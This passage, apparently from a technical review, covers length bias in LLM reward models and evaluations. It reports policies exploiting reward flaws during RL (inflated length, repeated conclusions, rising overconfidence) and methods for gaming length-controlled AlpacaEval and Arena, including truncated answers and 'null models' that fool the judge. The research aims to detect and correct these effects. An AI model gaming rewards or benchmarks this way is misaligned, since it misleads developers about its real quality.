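To correct this, Li and colleagues divided the answers into bands by length. They measured how the average score changed from band to band among correct answers, did the same among wrong answers, and subtracted the average of the two curves. Because they compared answers with the same outcome, the correction kept the part of the trend that reflected correctness. This avoids over-adjustment, but it requires knowing which reference answers are correct.

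Li and colleagues then trained four policies with different amounts of the correction. One had no correction, two used the curve up to 2,828 or 3,558 tokens and held it constant beyond that, and one used the full curve. The full curve subtracted 0.108 points from the scores of the shortest answers and added 0.129 to those of the longest. They calculated the correction's strength afterward, rather than setting it directly, by dividing the spread of the correction among eight answers to the same problem by the score gap between correct and wrong answers. They measured accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems on which the starting policy scored 21.2%.

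| Strength of correction | Training steps | Change in length | Answers cut off at the limit by the end | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35% | 5% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4% | 23% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +13% | 26% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +34% | 97% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Answers became a third shorter without a correction and a third longer with the full correction, where the 5,120-token limit probably kept them from growing further. Length changed least at a correction strength of 16%, well below the strength the reference data implied. All four policies finished below their best accuracy, and three finished less accurate than the starting policy.

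The run with the full correction clearly shows the reference distribution problem. Li and colleagues fitted the correction's curve on answers that finished within the limit, which were 74% of their sample. By the end of training, only 3% of the policy's answers finished. The correction was still adding points for length, but mostly to unfinished answers, which its reference data did not contain.

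The extra length came mostly from restating the conclusion. In the same run, the number of times an answer stated its conclusion rose from 1.8 to 68. This count tracked the loss of accuracy much better than length did (correlation of −0.87 versus −0.51). Simple checks for copied text would have missed these restatements, because exact repetition stayed at about 1%.

Li and colleagues also re-scored the policies' answers during training to test whether the score still separated correct answers from wrong ones, not whether it still varied with length. In the run with the full correction, the AUC for this separation fell only from 0.968 to 0.932, although the policy lost almost half of its peak accuracy. A reward can therefore keep ranking answers well overall while optimization exploits its flaws.

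The sweep had only one run per setting, and the runs with stronger corrections also lasted longer, so part of the trend may come from the additional training. Peak accuracy is the highest of many noisy measurements on 30 problems, and adjusting for this lowers the peak from 29.2% to 25.7%. The runs also had no KL penalty, so only the number and size of the updates limited how far the policy moved from its starting point. A penalty would probably have slowed the drift in both directions. A fifth run, with the full correction and rewards standardized within groups as in GRPO, gave nearly the same result. Length rose by 33%, and accuracy peaked at 28.3% and ended at 15.8%.

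### A reward of zero or one

Li and colleagues prevented most of this drift by turning the corrected score into a yes-or-no reward. An answer earned 1 if its corrected score was above 0.5215 and 0 otherwise. They chose the threshold using 512 answers from the starting policy, so that the share of answers above it matched the share that were correct. The yes-or-no reward agreed with the answer checker 93.4% of the time.

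The threshold limits how much the policy can gain from length. If making an answer longer raises its score by 0.1, a continuous reward increases for every answer, but a thresholded reward increases only for answers that scored between about 0.42 and 0.52. Few answers fall in that range, because the value model scores most of them near 0 or 1.

Three policies trained this way for 310 to 378 steps kept their average answer length within 13% of the starting value. Both the length correction and the threshold were necessary. With a fixed threshold of 0.6 and no correction, answers became 20% shorter within 100 steps and accuracy fell by about 4 points. The threshold was needed because the corrected score still correlated with length, at −0.26 among correct answers and +0.22 among wrong ones. These correlations partly cancel in an average, but a policy can exploit each separately.

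The three policies were stable, but none approached the 29.2% peak reached with the continuous reward. After 300 steps, one of them averaged 41.1% on four sets of test questions, compared with 40.0% for the starting policy and 41.8% for a policy trained with the answer checker itself. Exploitation also continued slowly. The share of answers that earned the reward exceeded the share that were correct by at most one percentage point at the start and by about 5 points at step 300. In a run that used the answer checker for a random half of the answers, the gap was only 1.3 points.

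It is unclear how well a yes-or-no reward would work for open-ended requests, which have no checker to show where the threshold belongs. Such a reward also gives a good answer and an excellent one the same score. *ODIN* tested a milder version, which caps very high and very low rewards and leaves the rest unchanged. A well-chosen cap improved PPO's results at lengths near the base policy's, but with ReMax a tight cap kept the policy from learning.

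The correction also needed adjusting when the answers changed. In a later experiment, Li and colleagues lowered the length limit from 5,120 to 4,096 tokens, which left about half the answers unfinished. They refitted the correction on answers generated under the new limit, but long and short answers with the same outcome still scored differently. The difference disappeared only after they multiplied the correction by 1.7. With the scaled correction, average answer length stayed roughly constant for 310 steps, and the policy was slightly more accurate than one trained with the answer checker under the same limit.

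Such checks required newly generated answers. Li and colleagues first estimated how the value model would perform under a 1,024-token limit by cutting existing long answers to that length. Of the shortened answers that scored above the threshold, 88% came from full answers that were correct. When they generated new answers under the real limit, almost none finished, and only 21% of the answers that scored above the threshold were correct.

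## When optimization moves to another feature

A correction can stop a policy's answers from getting longer but still change them in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues call one such failure bias substitution, in which a correction removes one undesired feature from the reward and optimization moves to another. This can happen because nuisance features are correlated with one another and most carry some information about quality, so reward models learn to reward several at once. Removing one then changes how much the policy gains from the others.

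### Two correlated features

Suppose a reward is quality + 0.6 × length + 0.3 × confidence, where confidence means how sure an answer sounds. All three are normally distributed under the base policy and measured in standard deviations. Quality is independent of the other two, but length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5 because longer answers contain more hedging.

As in the earlier Gaussian example, a feature's drift is its covariance with the reward divided by β. With β = 1, the drift in confidence is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. The bonus for confidence makes answers sound more confident, the bonus for length adds hedging, and the two effects cancel. If a developer subtracts exactly 0.6 × length from the reward, the length bias is gone, but confidence rises by 0.3 standard deviations because nothing offsets the unchanged confidence bonus.

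More generally, let *a* be the amount subtracted per unit of length and ρ the correlation between length and the second feature under the base policy. Compared with training on the uncorrected reward, the average of the second feature changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{second feature}} = -\frac{\rho\, a}{\beta}.$$

| Correlation of length and confidence | Drift in confidence, original reward | Drift in confidence, corrected reward | Change |
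|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The side effect is welcome when two nuisance features are positively correlated. If long answers tend to have more headings, correcting for length also reduces the number of headings. The same formula applies to quality, so if longer answers are better under the base policy, the correction lowers quality.

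Rescaling can cause substitution even without a correlation. In the middle row, removing the length term reduces the reward's standard deviation from 1.20 to 1.04. If the developer rescales the corrected reward to a standard deviation of 1.20, the drift in confidence grows from 0.30 to 0.35. GRPO's standardization has a similar effect.

### Features linked to length

Optimization could plausibly move from length to confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that language models hedge and elaborate more when they are uncertain, which makes their answers longer. A length penalty therefore discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure".

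Sycophancy is also linked to length, but the direction varies. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post. When they instead measured sycophancy by the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts, they found no reliable link with length. They also cite a study by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit either sycophancy or a preference for verbosity also came to exploit the other. A length penalty could increase sycophancy in one setting and reduce it in another, so a developer needs to measure the correlation on the base policy's own answers.

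### A length penalty and overconfidence

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in full training runs. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each penalty setting with four random seeds, for twelve runs in total.

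They measured length on 50 held-out UltraFeedback prompts. For confidence, they asked each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was correct. Another language model graded the answers. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and tested sycophancy by questioning the policy's answers and counting how often it abandoned a correct one.

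| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
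| Correct answers abandoned when questioned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the strongest penalty, answers were 17% shorter than without one, and MMLU accuracy held. But on TriviaQA the policy became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. All three changes were statistically significant. Training without a penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. Sycophancy showed no clear trend. At 4 points, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish reliably from noise.

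#### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm that measuring length would not reveal, but weaker evidence that optimization moved to confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 15. Most of the increase in overconfidence therefore came from the drop in accuracy, which a preference for confident answers does not explain by itself. The penalty may have damaged the policy's written answers in some other way. MMLU might not detect such damage because its answers are single letters.

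Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the reward depended more on confidence among the trained policy's answers. They suggest testing this by regressing the reward on stated confidence within each prompt, with length held fixed. By the formula above, confidence can rise only if the reward depends on it, but that dependence does not have to grow. They also measured confidence only as a stated probability on trivia questions, so it is unclear whether the answers that the reward model scored during training sounded more confident.

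The penalty was also a fixed amount rather than an estimate of the reward model's bias. Eight points per 100 tokens is large for a Skywork reward model, comparable to the typical gap between a preferred and a rejected response. This reward model scored longer answers only slightly higher in the best-of-64 experiment, so a fitted correction would probably have been much weaker. Answers also grew by only 12 tokens without a penalty, so there was little growth to correct, though a 256-token cap during training may have limited it. The strongest penalty made answers 22 tokens shorter than before training, so the experiment is closer to a test of over-penalizing length than of removing a length bias.

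The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Even in that setting, the size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. Under the strongest penalty, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52. The choice of questions alone cannot explain an interval that wide, which suggests that the four runs differed considerably.

Lamparth and colleagues cite two studies that make substitution more plausible but don't confirm it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy audited the same reward model by rewriting responses to add a feature while keeping their length the same. The reward model favored 10 of 17 candidate features that an AI judge disliked, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words. A policy could therefore exploit other weaknesses in this reward model. Miao and colleagues trained three policies using PPO with a fixed length penalty. Answer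 quality still declined late in training, which they attributed to overcautious refusals. But they did not compare the number of refusals with that of a policy trained without the penalty.

### Classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward to separate bias substitution from other failures. They classify the correction by how the true reward changed and whether any nuisance feature other than the targeted one changed on average.

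| True reward | Other nuisance features unchanged | Another nuisance feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The strongest penalty in the GRPO experiment falls under harmful substitution when TriviaQA accuracy is used as a proxy for true reward. Contaminated success is the easiest failure to overlook because the policy improves, so a developer has little reason to look for a side effect.

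Overcorrection may occur because the developer subtracted too much or because the feature carried real information about quality (over-adjustment). To distinguish these causes, Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting only a fraction of the correction and retraining. If some fraction gives a higher true reward than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction removed useful information.

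The classes count any change in another nuisance feature, including a decrease. If a length correction also reduced unnecessary headings and improved the answers, it would count as a contaminated success, even though most developers would be pleased with it. Developers who use these classes should therefore also report whether each feature increased or decreased.

### Why fixed data cannot identify the outcome

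Developers usually check a correction on audit data, a fixed set of prompts and responses such as a reward model benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues use the four cases described earlier, in which only the base policy changes, to prove that no score calculated on audit data alone can always distinguish success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection.

In their proof, the reward is the sum of three features, here called length, confidence and quality, and quality is the true reward. In the audit data, the three features are uncorrelated, and the correction removes length exactly. The four base policies differ only in how strongly length correlates with confidence and quality. The table shows the effect of the correction at β = 1.

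| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Each change equals the negative of the correlation between length and that feature, as the drift formula predicts. In the second and third rows, the "substitution" is a fall in confidence. The proof also holds if the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5, but confidence then rises.

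We can't learn anything about the base policy's correlations from a benchmark whose responses come from another source, no matter how many comparisons or features we add.

The proof shows that some sets of base policies are indistinguishable, but not how often developers encounter them. It applies only when the audit data differ from the base policy's own responses. If the audit data are samples from the base policy and β is known, the reweighting method described earlier can estimate both changes, though it again becomes less reliable under strong optimization.

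### What the policy's own responses add

A second theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring the average true reward and the average of every nuisance feature under both optimized policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the classes depend only on these averages.

The theorem assumes that the developer can measure the true reward and has a complete list of nuisance features. In practice, developers can only approximate both. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and note that a clean result rules out substitution only among the listed features. They recommend measuring the true reward with a judge that does not share the reward model's criteria. They also recommend testing at least two base policies from different model families, because the outcome depends on the base policy.

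Training two policies for every candidate correction takes a lot of compute. Best-of-N selection or a short training run can be used instead and takes less, though best-of-N can miss responses that the base policy almost never produces. Averages can also hide changes. A policy's average confidence may not move if a correction makes it much more confident on hard questions and much less confident on easy ones.

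Correcting for several features at once leaves fewer features for optimization to move to. But the same formula applies to each corrected feature, so every additional correction can shift the features that remain. Correcting for correlated features together can also remove information about quality that they share.

### How well audit scores predict outcomes

The impossibility theorem rules out certainty, but audit scores can still be useful predictors. Lamparth and colleagues describe a systematic test from *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024). Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with increasing amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. For each policy, they then treated each of the other nine models in turn as the true reward and measured how far the policy fell short.

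The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the outcome was 0.75 under best-of-N, 0.61 under PPO, and 0.67 under PPO with a moderate KL penalty. Using more responses per prompt in the benchmark raised the correlation by only about 0.05. Accuracy can therefore help developers discard poor reward models. But it is less useful for choosing between good ones, because reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to substantially different outcomes.

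Other results are mixed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that scores on its benchmark correlate highly with best-of-N performance. Lamparth and colleagues point out that, in the same paper's PPO experiments, high-scoring reward models did not always perform well when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. They also cite a comparison of four reward models by Ivison and colleagues, in which the model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy. That comparison is weak evidence because the policies' average scores differed by only 1.2 points and each came from a single run. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites research in which a reward model's worst results predicted policy performance better than its average.

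None of these studies tests a correction for a single feature. Label noise makes a reward model worse in general, which a benchmark can detect. A length correction may leave overall accuracy almost unchanged while altering how much reward the policy gets for confidence. The correlation of 0.61 therefore probably overstates how well a benchmark would detect bias substitution.

### Thirty published corrections

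In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) note that targeted corrections such as ODIN generally address one bias at a time. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers, including this one, and found that none reported enough evidence to show that its correction succeeded without side effects.

| Evidence about the trained or selected policy | Works |
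|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but too few other features measured | 12 |
| Effect of the correction on true reward not established | 13 |

For two of the five works in the first row, the evidence comes from the best-of-64 experiment, not from the original papers, which reported favorable results. A third, the DPO length penalty of Park and colleagues, lowered the win rate on a summarization task from about 56% to 45% at one setting. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

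The survey does not show that substitution is common. A method can fail this standard simply because nobody measured the other features, and the standard is stricter than anything the field required when most of these papers appeared. Still, none of the 30 works measured the confidence of the trained policy's answers, which is the feature that rose in the GRPO experiment.

Researchers who did measure something else sometimes found that it had changed. Srivastava and colleagues trained a reward model to ignore irrelevant features, which raised a DPO policy's length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%. The same reward model also had a small side effect that the win rate would not reveal. Under best-of-N, it selected more refusals of harmless requests than the uncorrected model at every N, by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

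Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted a reward model's training comparisons to reduce its biases. Accuracy on one group of easy safety comparisons fell by 44 points. They traced the fall to the reduced weight on comparisons that preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. The new reward model was therefore more likely to favor short refusals of harmless requests. They did not train a policy on it, so it is unknown how far a policy would have moved toward refusing.

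### Precedents from image classification

Researchers observed the same pattern earlier in image classifiers, which often rely on shortcuts such as a watermark or the background of a photograph. Zhiheng Li and colleagues studied images with more than one shortcut in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). When a training method used labels for one shortcut to reduce the classifier's reliance on it, the classifier relied more on the unlabeled shortcut than it did after ordinary training. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of similar problems in language models, lists measuring how shortcuts affect one another as a direction for future research.

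Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear classifier. The training data include edited images, for example with a new background but the same label, so that the classifier learns to ignore the edited feature. As the edits cover more shortcuts, accuracy on the worst-affected group of images never falls. But accuracy on other groups can fall, because a removed shortcut may have been canceling out another that pointed in the opposite direction. In the two-feature example, the length bonus offset the confidence bonus in the same way. Neural networks trained on synthetic and real images showed the predicted pattern.

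This is a reason to keep correcting more features even if side effects appear. But Alavi's guarantee applies to a classifier tested on fixed groups of images, whereas a policy can shift toward whichever kind of answer still earns too much reward. The guarantee also assumes the edits are valid. In the linear model with noise-free training data, a single edit that wrongly changes the object can make the classifier ignore the object entirely.

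## Judging the trained policy at equal length and style

Many comparisons in the last two sections relied on length-adjusted win rates. Like a corrected reward, these adjustments are fitted on particular responses and may not work on others. Model developers optimize against them by choosing training data, settings and model versions partly by score. A length control that worked on existing models may therefore fail on later ones tuned to score well under it.

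### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the opponent. The raw win rate is the average probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* estimates what this rate would be if every answer were as long as the opponent's. It starts from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference between model m and opponent b on instruction x:

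$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh(\Delta_x / s) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

- The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the model's general strength relative to the opponent.
- In the length term, Δ_x is how much longer the model's answer is, and s is the standard deviation of these differences over all instructions. The tanh function levels off at 1, so extra length has a diminishing effect. The coefficient φ_m is the strength of the length effect for this model.
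- In the instruction term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the opponent, and the ψ coefficients allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

The method estimates the difficulties once, from more than 120 models on the leaderboard, and then fits the other coefficients separately for each model, so a new submission doesn't change earlier scores. It then sets Δ_x to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the predicted probabilities over the instructions.

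Suppose a verbose model has a relative strength of −0.5 and a length coefficient of 1, s is 600 characters, and there are only three instructions.

| Instruction | Extra characters | Length term | Instruction term | Win probability | Win probability at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 68% | 50% |
| Second | 1,200 | 0.96 | 0 | 61% | 38% |
| Third | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 27% | 27% |
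| Average | | | | 52% | 38% |

The model narrowly beats its opponent on the raw win rate but clearly loses at equal length.

A developer could exploit this regression by truncating the answers on which a model does badly. Those answers would lose, but the regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at full length. To test this, the researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the controlled rate was 25.9%. Adding a weak penalty on the size of φ_m, so that the regression attributes poor results to general strength before length, reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, still three times the raw rate. The four intact versions of GPT-4 in the leaderboard's top 15 had controlled rates of at least 30.2%, so the attack would have lowered GPT-4's score.

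A simpler control computes the win rate separately for instructions where the model's answer is longer and those where it is shorter, then averages the two rates with equal weight. The same attack raised this score by 40.8 points, probably because the few intact answers made up most of one group and so counted for almost half of the total.

### Results on the 2024 leaderboard

The main evidence for the method was its agreement with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers to their prompt. Across 38 models, controlling for length raised the rank correlation between the two leaderboards from 0.94 to 0.98, an increase that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The Arena ranking did not control for length at the time, and its voters tend to favor longer answers. The result therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had a stronger length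 bias than the voters and that the correction brought the two closer together, but it is weaker evidence that the correction isolates quality.

The researchers also asked six models for answers that were as detailed or as concise as possible. For GPT-4 Turbo, the raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but the controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The typical variation fell from 25% to 10% of a model's average score. In percentage points, however, the range shrank substantially for only two of the six models. It shrank from 15.2 to 12.1 points for Claude 2.1 and grew from 5.4 to 6.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the remaining variation may be legitimate, because models asked to be brief can leave out useful information.

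The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, gained 20 places under the new method. A Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, lost eight. Open models trained on human feedback lost the most, which is consistent with their developers having exploited the length bias, deliberately or not.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, applied a similar correction to human votes (*Does style matter?*, 2024). The site's ordinary ranking uses a Bradley-Terry model with one strength for each language model. Style control adds four features: the differences between the two answers in the number of tokens, headers, bold elements and lists. It divides each difference by the sum of the two values, so a 20-token difference becomes 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only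 0.02 when they have 500 and 520. A single regression on the current pool of votes estimates both the model strengths and the style coefficients.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

The features are normalized to make the coefficients comparable. If one unit is a standard deviation, an answer one unit longer than an equally strong model's wins 56% of the time. Omitting length from the regression makes the formatting coefficients two to four times as large. This is probably the omitted-variable problem again, since longer answers contain more formatting.

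The correction moved several well-known models. Ranks can be shared.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus moved more under the formatting control than under the length control, although length had by far the largest coefficient. A model's rank depends on both how much voters care about each feature and how the model's style differs from its rivals'.

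Arena uses the same style coefficients for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each. Sharing coefficients helps when a model always writes long answers, because the effect of length can still be estimated from votes on other models. But it assumes that extra length has the same effect whichever model wrote the answer. LMSYS also cautions that the analysis is observational. For example, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression would then attribute part of that improvement to style.

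#### The site in late 2026

The site is now called Arena, and its *FAQ* still describes a Bradley-Terry model with additional features for style control. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the ranking code and a fraction of the votes are public.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two cases in which new data required a new method. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on search-based answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. It made the ranking without style control the default for search while it studied the difference. In May 2026, it began counting votes from single-model chats that it had converted into two-model comparisons. These chats had longer and harder prompts, and the votes showed two new biases, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier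 replies. Arena added a feature to the regression for each bias.

Refitting on current votes keeps the coefficients up to date, but only for features included in the model. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added sentiment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* after newer models began to seem more emotionally expressive. Since July 2026, Arena has also offered rankings produced by reward models based on its users' votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. These reward models can learn the voters' preference for length, so their rankings may need the same corrections as a reward used for training.

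### When a model has no short answers

Estimating a length effect separately for each model requires both long and short answers from that model, which is the positivity condition described earlier. Suppose a policy's answers are on average 2,000 characters longer than the opponent's, with a standard deviation of 500. The tanh term is then 0.995 for an answer that is 1,500 characters longer and 0.9999 for one that is 2,500 longer. Because the term is almost constant, the data determine only the sum of the model's strength and its length coefficient. The penalty and a few unusually short answers determine how the regression divides that sum, and the controlled win rate depends entirely on this division.

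*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* reports that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a stronger model's answers raised its controlled win rate by 7.0 points and made its answers 1,883 characters longer. On two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, this policy gained at most 2.5 and 5.1 points. The policy that did best on MixEval-Hard gained 7.7 and 6.0 points there, but its controlled win rate rose by only 5.1 points and its answers grew by only 520 characters. The researchers suggest that a lack of short answers inflated the first policy's win rate, though they did not test this.

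The table shows how length requests affect a single model. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for answers in five length ranges and compared them with its ordinary answers.

| Requested length (words) | Actual average | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 364 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
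| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The control works fairly well up to 800 words. Beyond that, the raw win rate falls by 4 points but the controlled rate falls by 18. The longest answers may be somewhat worse, but a gap this large suggests that the regression is extrapolating badly. If so, the controlled rate is too low for these answers, the opposite of the suspected inflation in the fine-tuned Llama model. Yuan and colleagues (2024) found a smaller effect of the same kind. One model's controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

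### Matching lengths instead of adjusting for them

Hu and colleagues proposed an alternative, AdapAlpaca, that compares answers of similar length directly, without estimating a length coefficient. It uses the GPT-4 Turbo answers from the five length ranges as references, so a 150-word answer is compared with one of at most 200 words, and a 500-word answer with one of 400 to 600 words.

Hu and colleagues tested both methods against the judgments of 25 people from the technology industry or research. Three models answered the AlpacaEval instructions with the concise, detailed and quality-raising prompts described earlier. The controlled win rates differed from human preferences on the original pairs by 6 to 24 points. But those pairs differ in length, so the human preferences include the length effect that the regression is supposed to remove. The human judgments of length-matched pairs, in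 the fourth column, are a fairer standard.

| Model and style | Controlled win rate | Human, original pairs | Human, matched pairs | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 35.2% | 10.8% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 54.1% | 61.6% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, quality prompt | 49.4% | 66.7% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 25.7% | 5.7% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
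| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 38.6% | 46.1% | 42.0% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, quality prompt | 42.6% | 53.5% | 51.6% | 50.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 31.0% | 9.2% | 8.6% | 7.4% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 38.5% | 45.5% | 40.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, quality prompt | 40.6% | 46.6% | 43.2% | 44.0% |

By this standard, the average error of the controlled win rate falls from 13.6 to 8.3 points. The regression overrates concise answers in all three models and underrates the other six sets. AdapAlpaca's average error is about one point.

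The two methods also measure different things, so some disagreement is expected. For a concise answer, the regression estimates how well it would do if it were as long as a normal opponent's answer, while AdapAlpaca measures how well it does against an equally short one. A model that is bad at writing short answers could therefore score well on the regression and badly on AdapAlpaca.

The quality of AdapAlpaca's opponents depends on how well GPT-4 Turbo writes at the requested length. GPT-4 Turbo's 800-to-1,000-word answers did worse than its 600-to-800-word answers against the same opponent, so a developer could give a model slightly weaker opponents by making the model's answers longer. The length ranges are also wide enough that a 390-word answer can be compared with a 210-word one.

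Matching can still help measure how much of a policy's improvement comes from length. Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2 models of three sizes before and after DPO, which made their answers 39% to 45% longer. Win rates rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points on the length-matched AdapAlpaca. Most of the gain therefore remained at matched length, although the two benchmarks use different opponents, so their points may not be exactly comparable.

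### Whether the control survived optimization

The correlation of 0.98 comes from a March 2024 leaderboard, before developers could aim for a high controlled score. Later results give reason to doubt that the score still tracks general ability. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with four methods, including DPO. On one dataset, all four raised the model's controlled win rate from 18.1% to between 46% and 51%. Claude 3 Opus, a much stronger general model, had scored 40.4% against the same opponent in 2024.

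A ranking that puts these policies above Claude 3 Opus is no longer a reliable guide to general ability, even though they may have become very good at AlpacaEval's fairly simple requests and they optimized the reward model ArmoRM, not the benchmark's judge. Matrenok and colleagues note that a higher AlpacaEval score from training on a narrow chat dataset does not show where the model has become worse. Remeasuring the correlation with human votes on models trained this way would be a more direct test.

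Deliberate attacks do more damage. In 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues built "null models", which return the same text whatever the instruction. One reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% with a text designed to confuse the judge. Length control does not prevent this, because the attack exploits a weakness in the judge other than its length bias.

Human votes are harder to manipulate in this way, but developers can still optimize for them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes undisclosed private testing on Arena, selective reporting of scores, and unequal access to data that allowed overfitting. Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score is best-of-N selection with the leaderboard score as the reward. It favors lucky scores and whatever voters like, including any style feature missing from the regression. Since September 2025, Arena has labeled the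 score of a model it tested anonymously as preliminary until the released model receives enough new votes.

### A correction refitted for each policy

Matrenok and colleagues also report a length-controlled version of the ArmoRM reward, for which they fit a new correction to each trained policy. They observed that ArmoRM's verbosity penalty, which was fitted on UltraFeedback, left a length bias on responses unlike those in that dataset. This is direct evidence that such a correction can fail outside its reference data.

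Their procedure has three steps:

1. For each test prompt, they sample responses from the base policy and calculate the mean and standard deviation of length (μ_L and σ_L) and of reward (μ_R and σ_R).
2. They express the length and reward of each trained policy's response in these units and fit a line to all of that policy's responses. Its slope is k.
3. They subtract the part of the reward that the line attributes to the difference in length from the base policy:

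$$r_{\text{LC}} = r - k\,\frac{L - \mu_L}{\sigma_L}\,\sigma_R.$$

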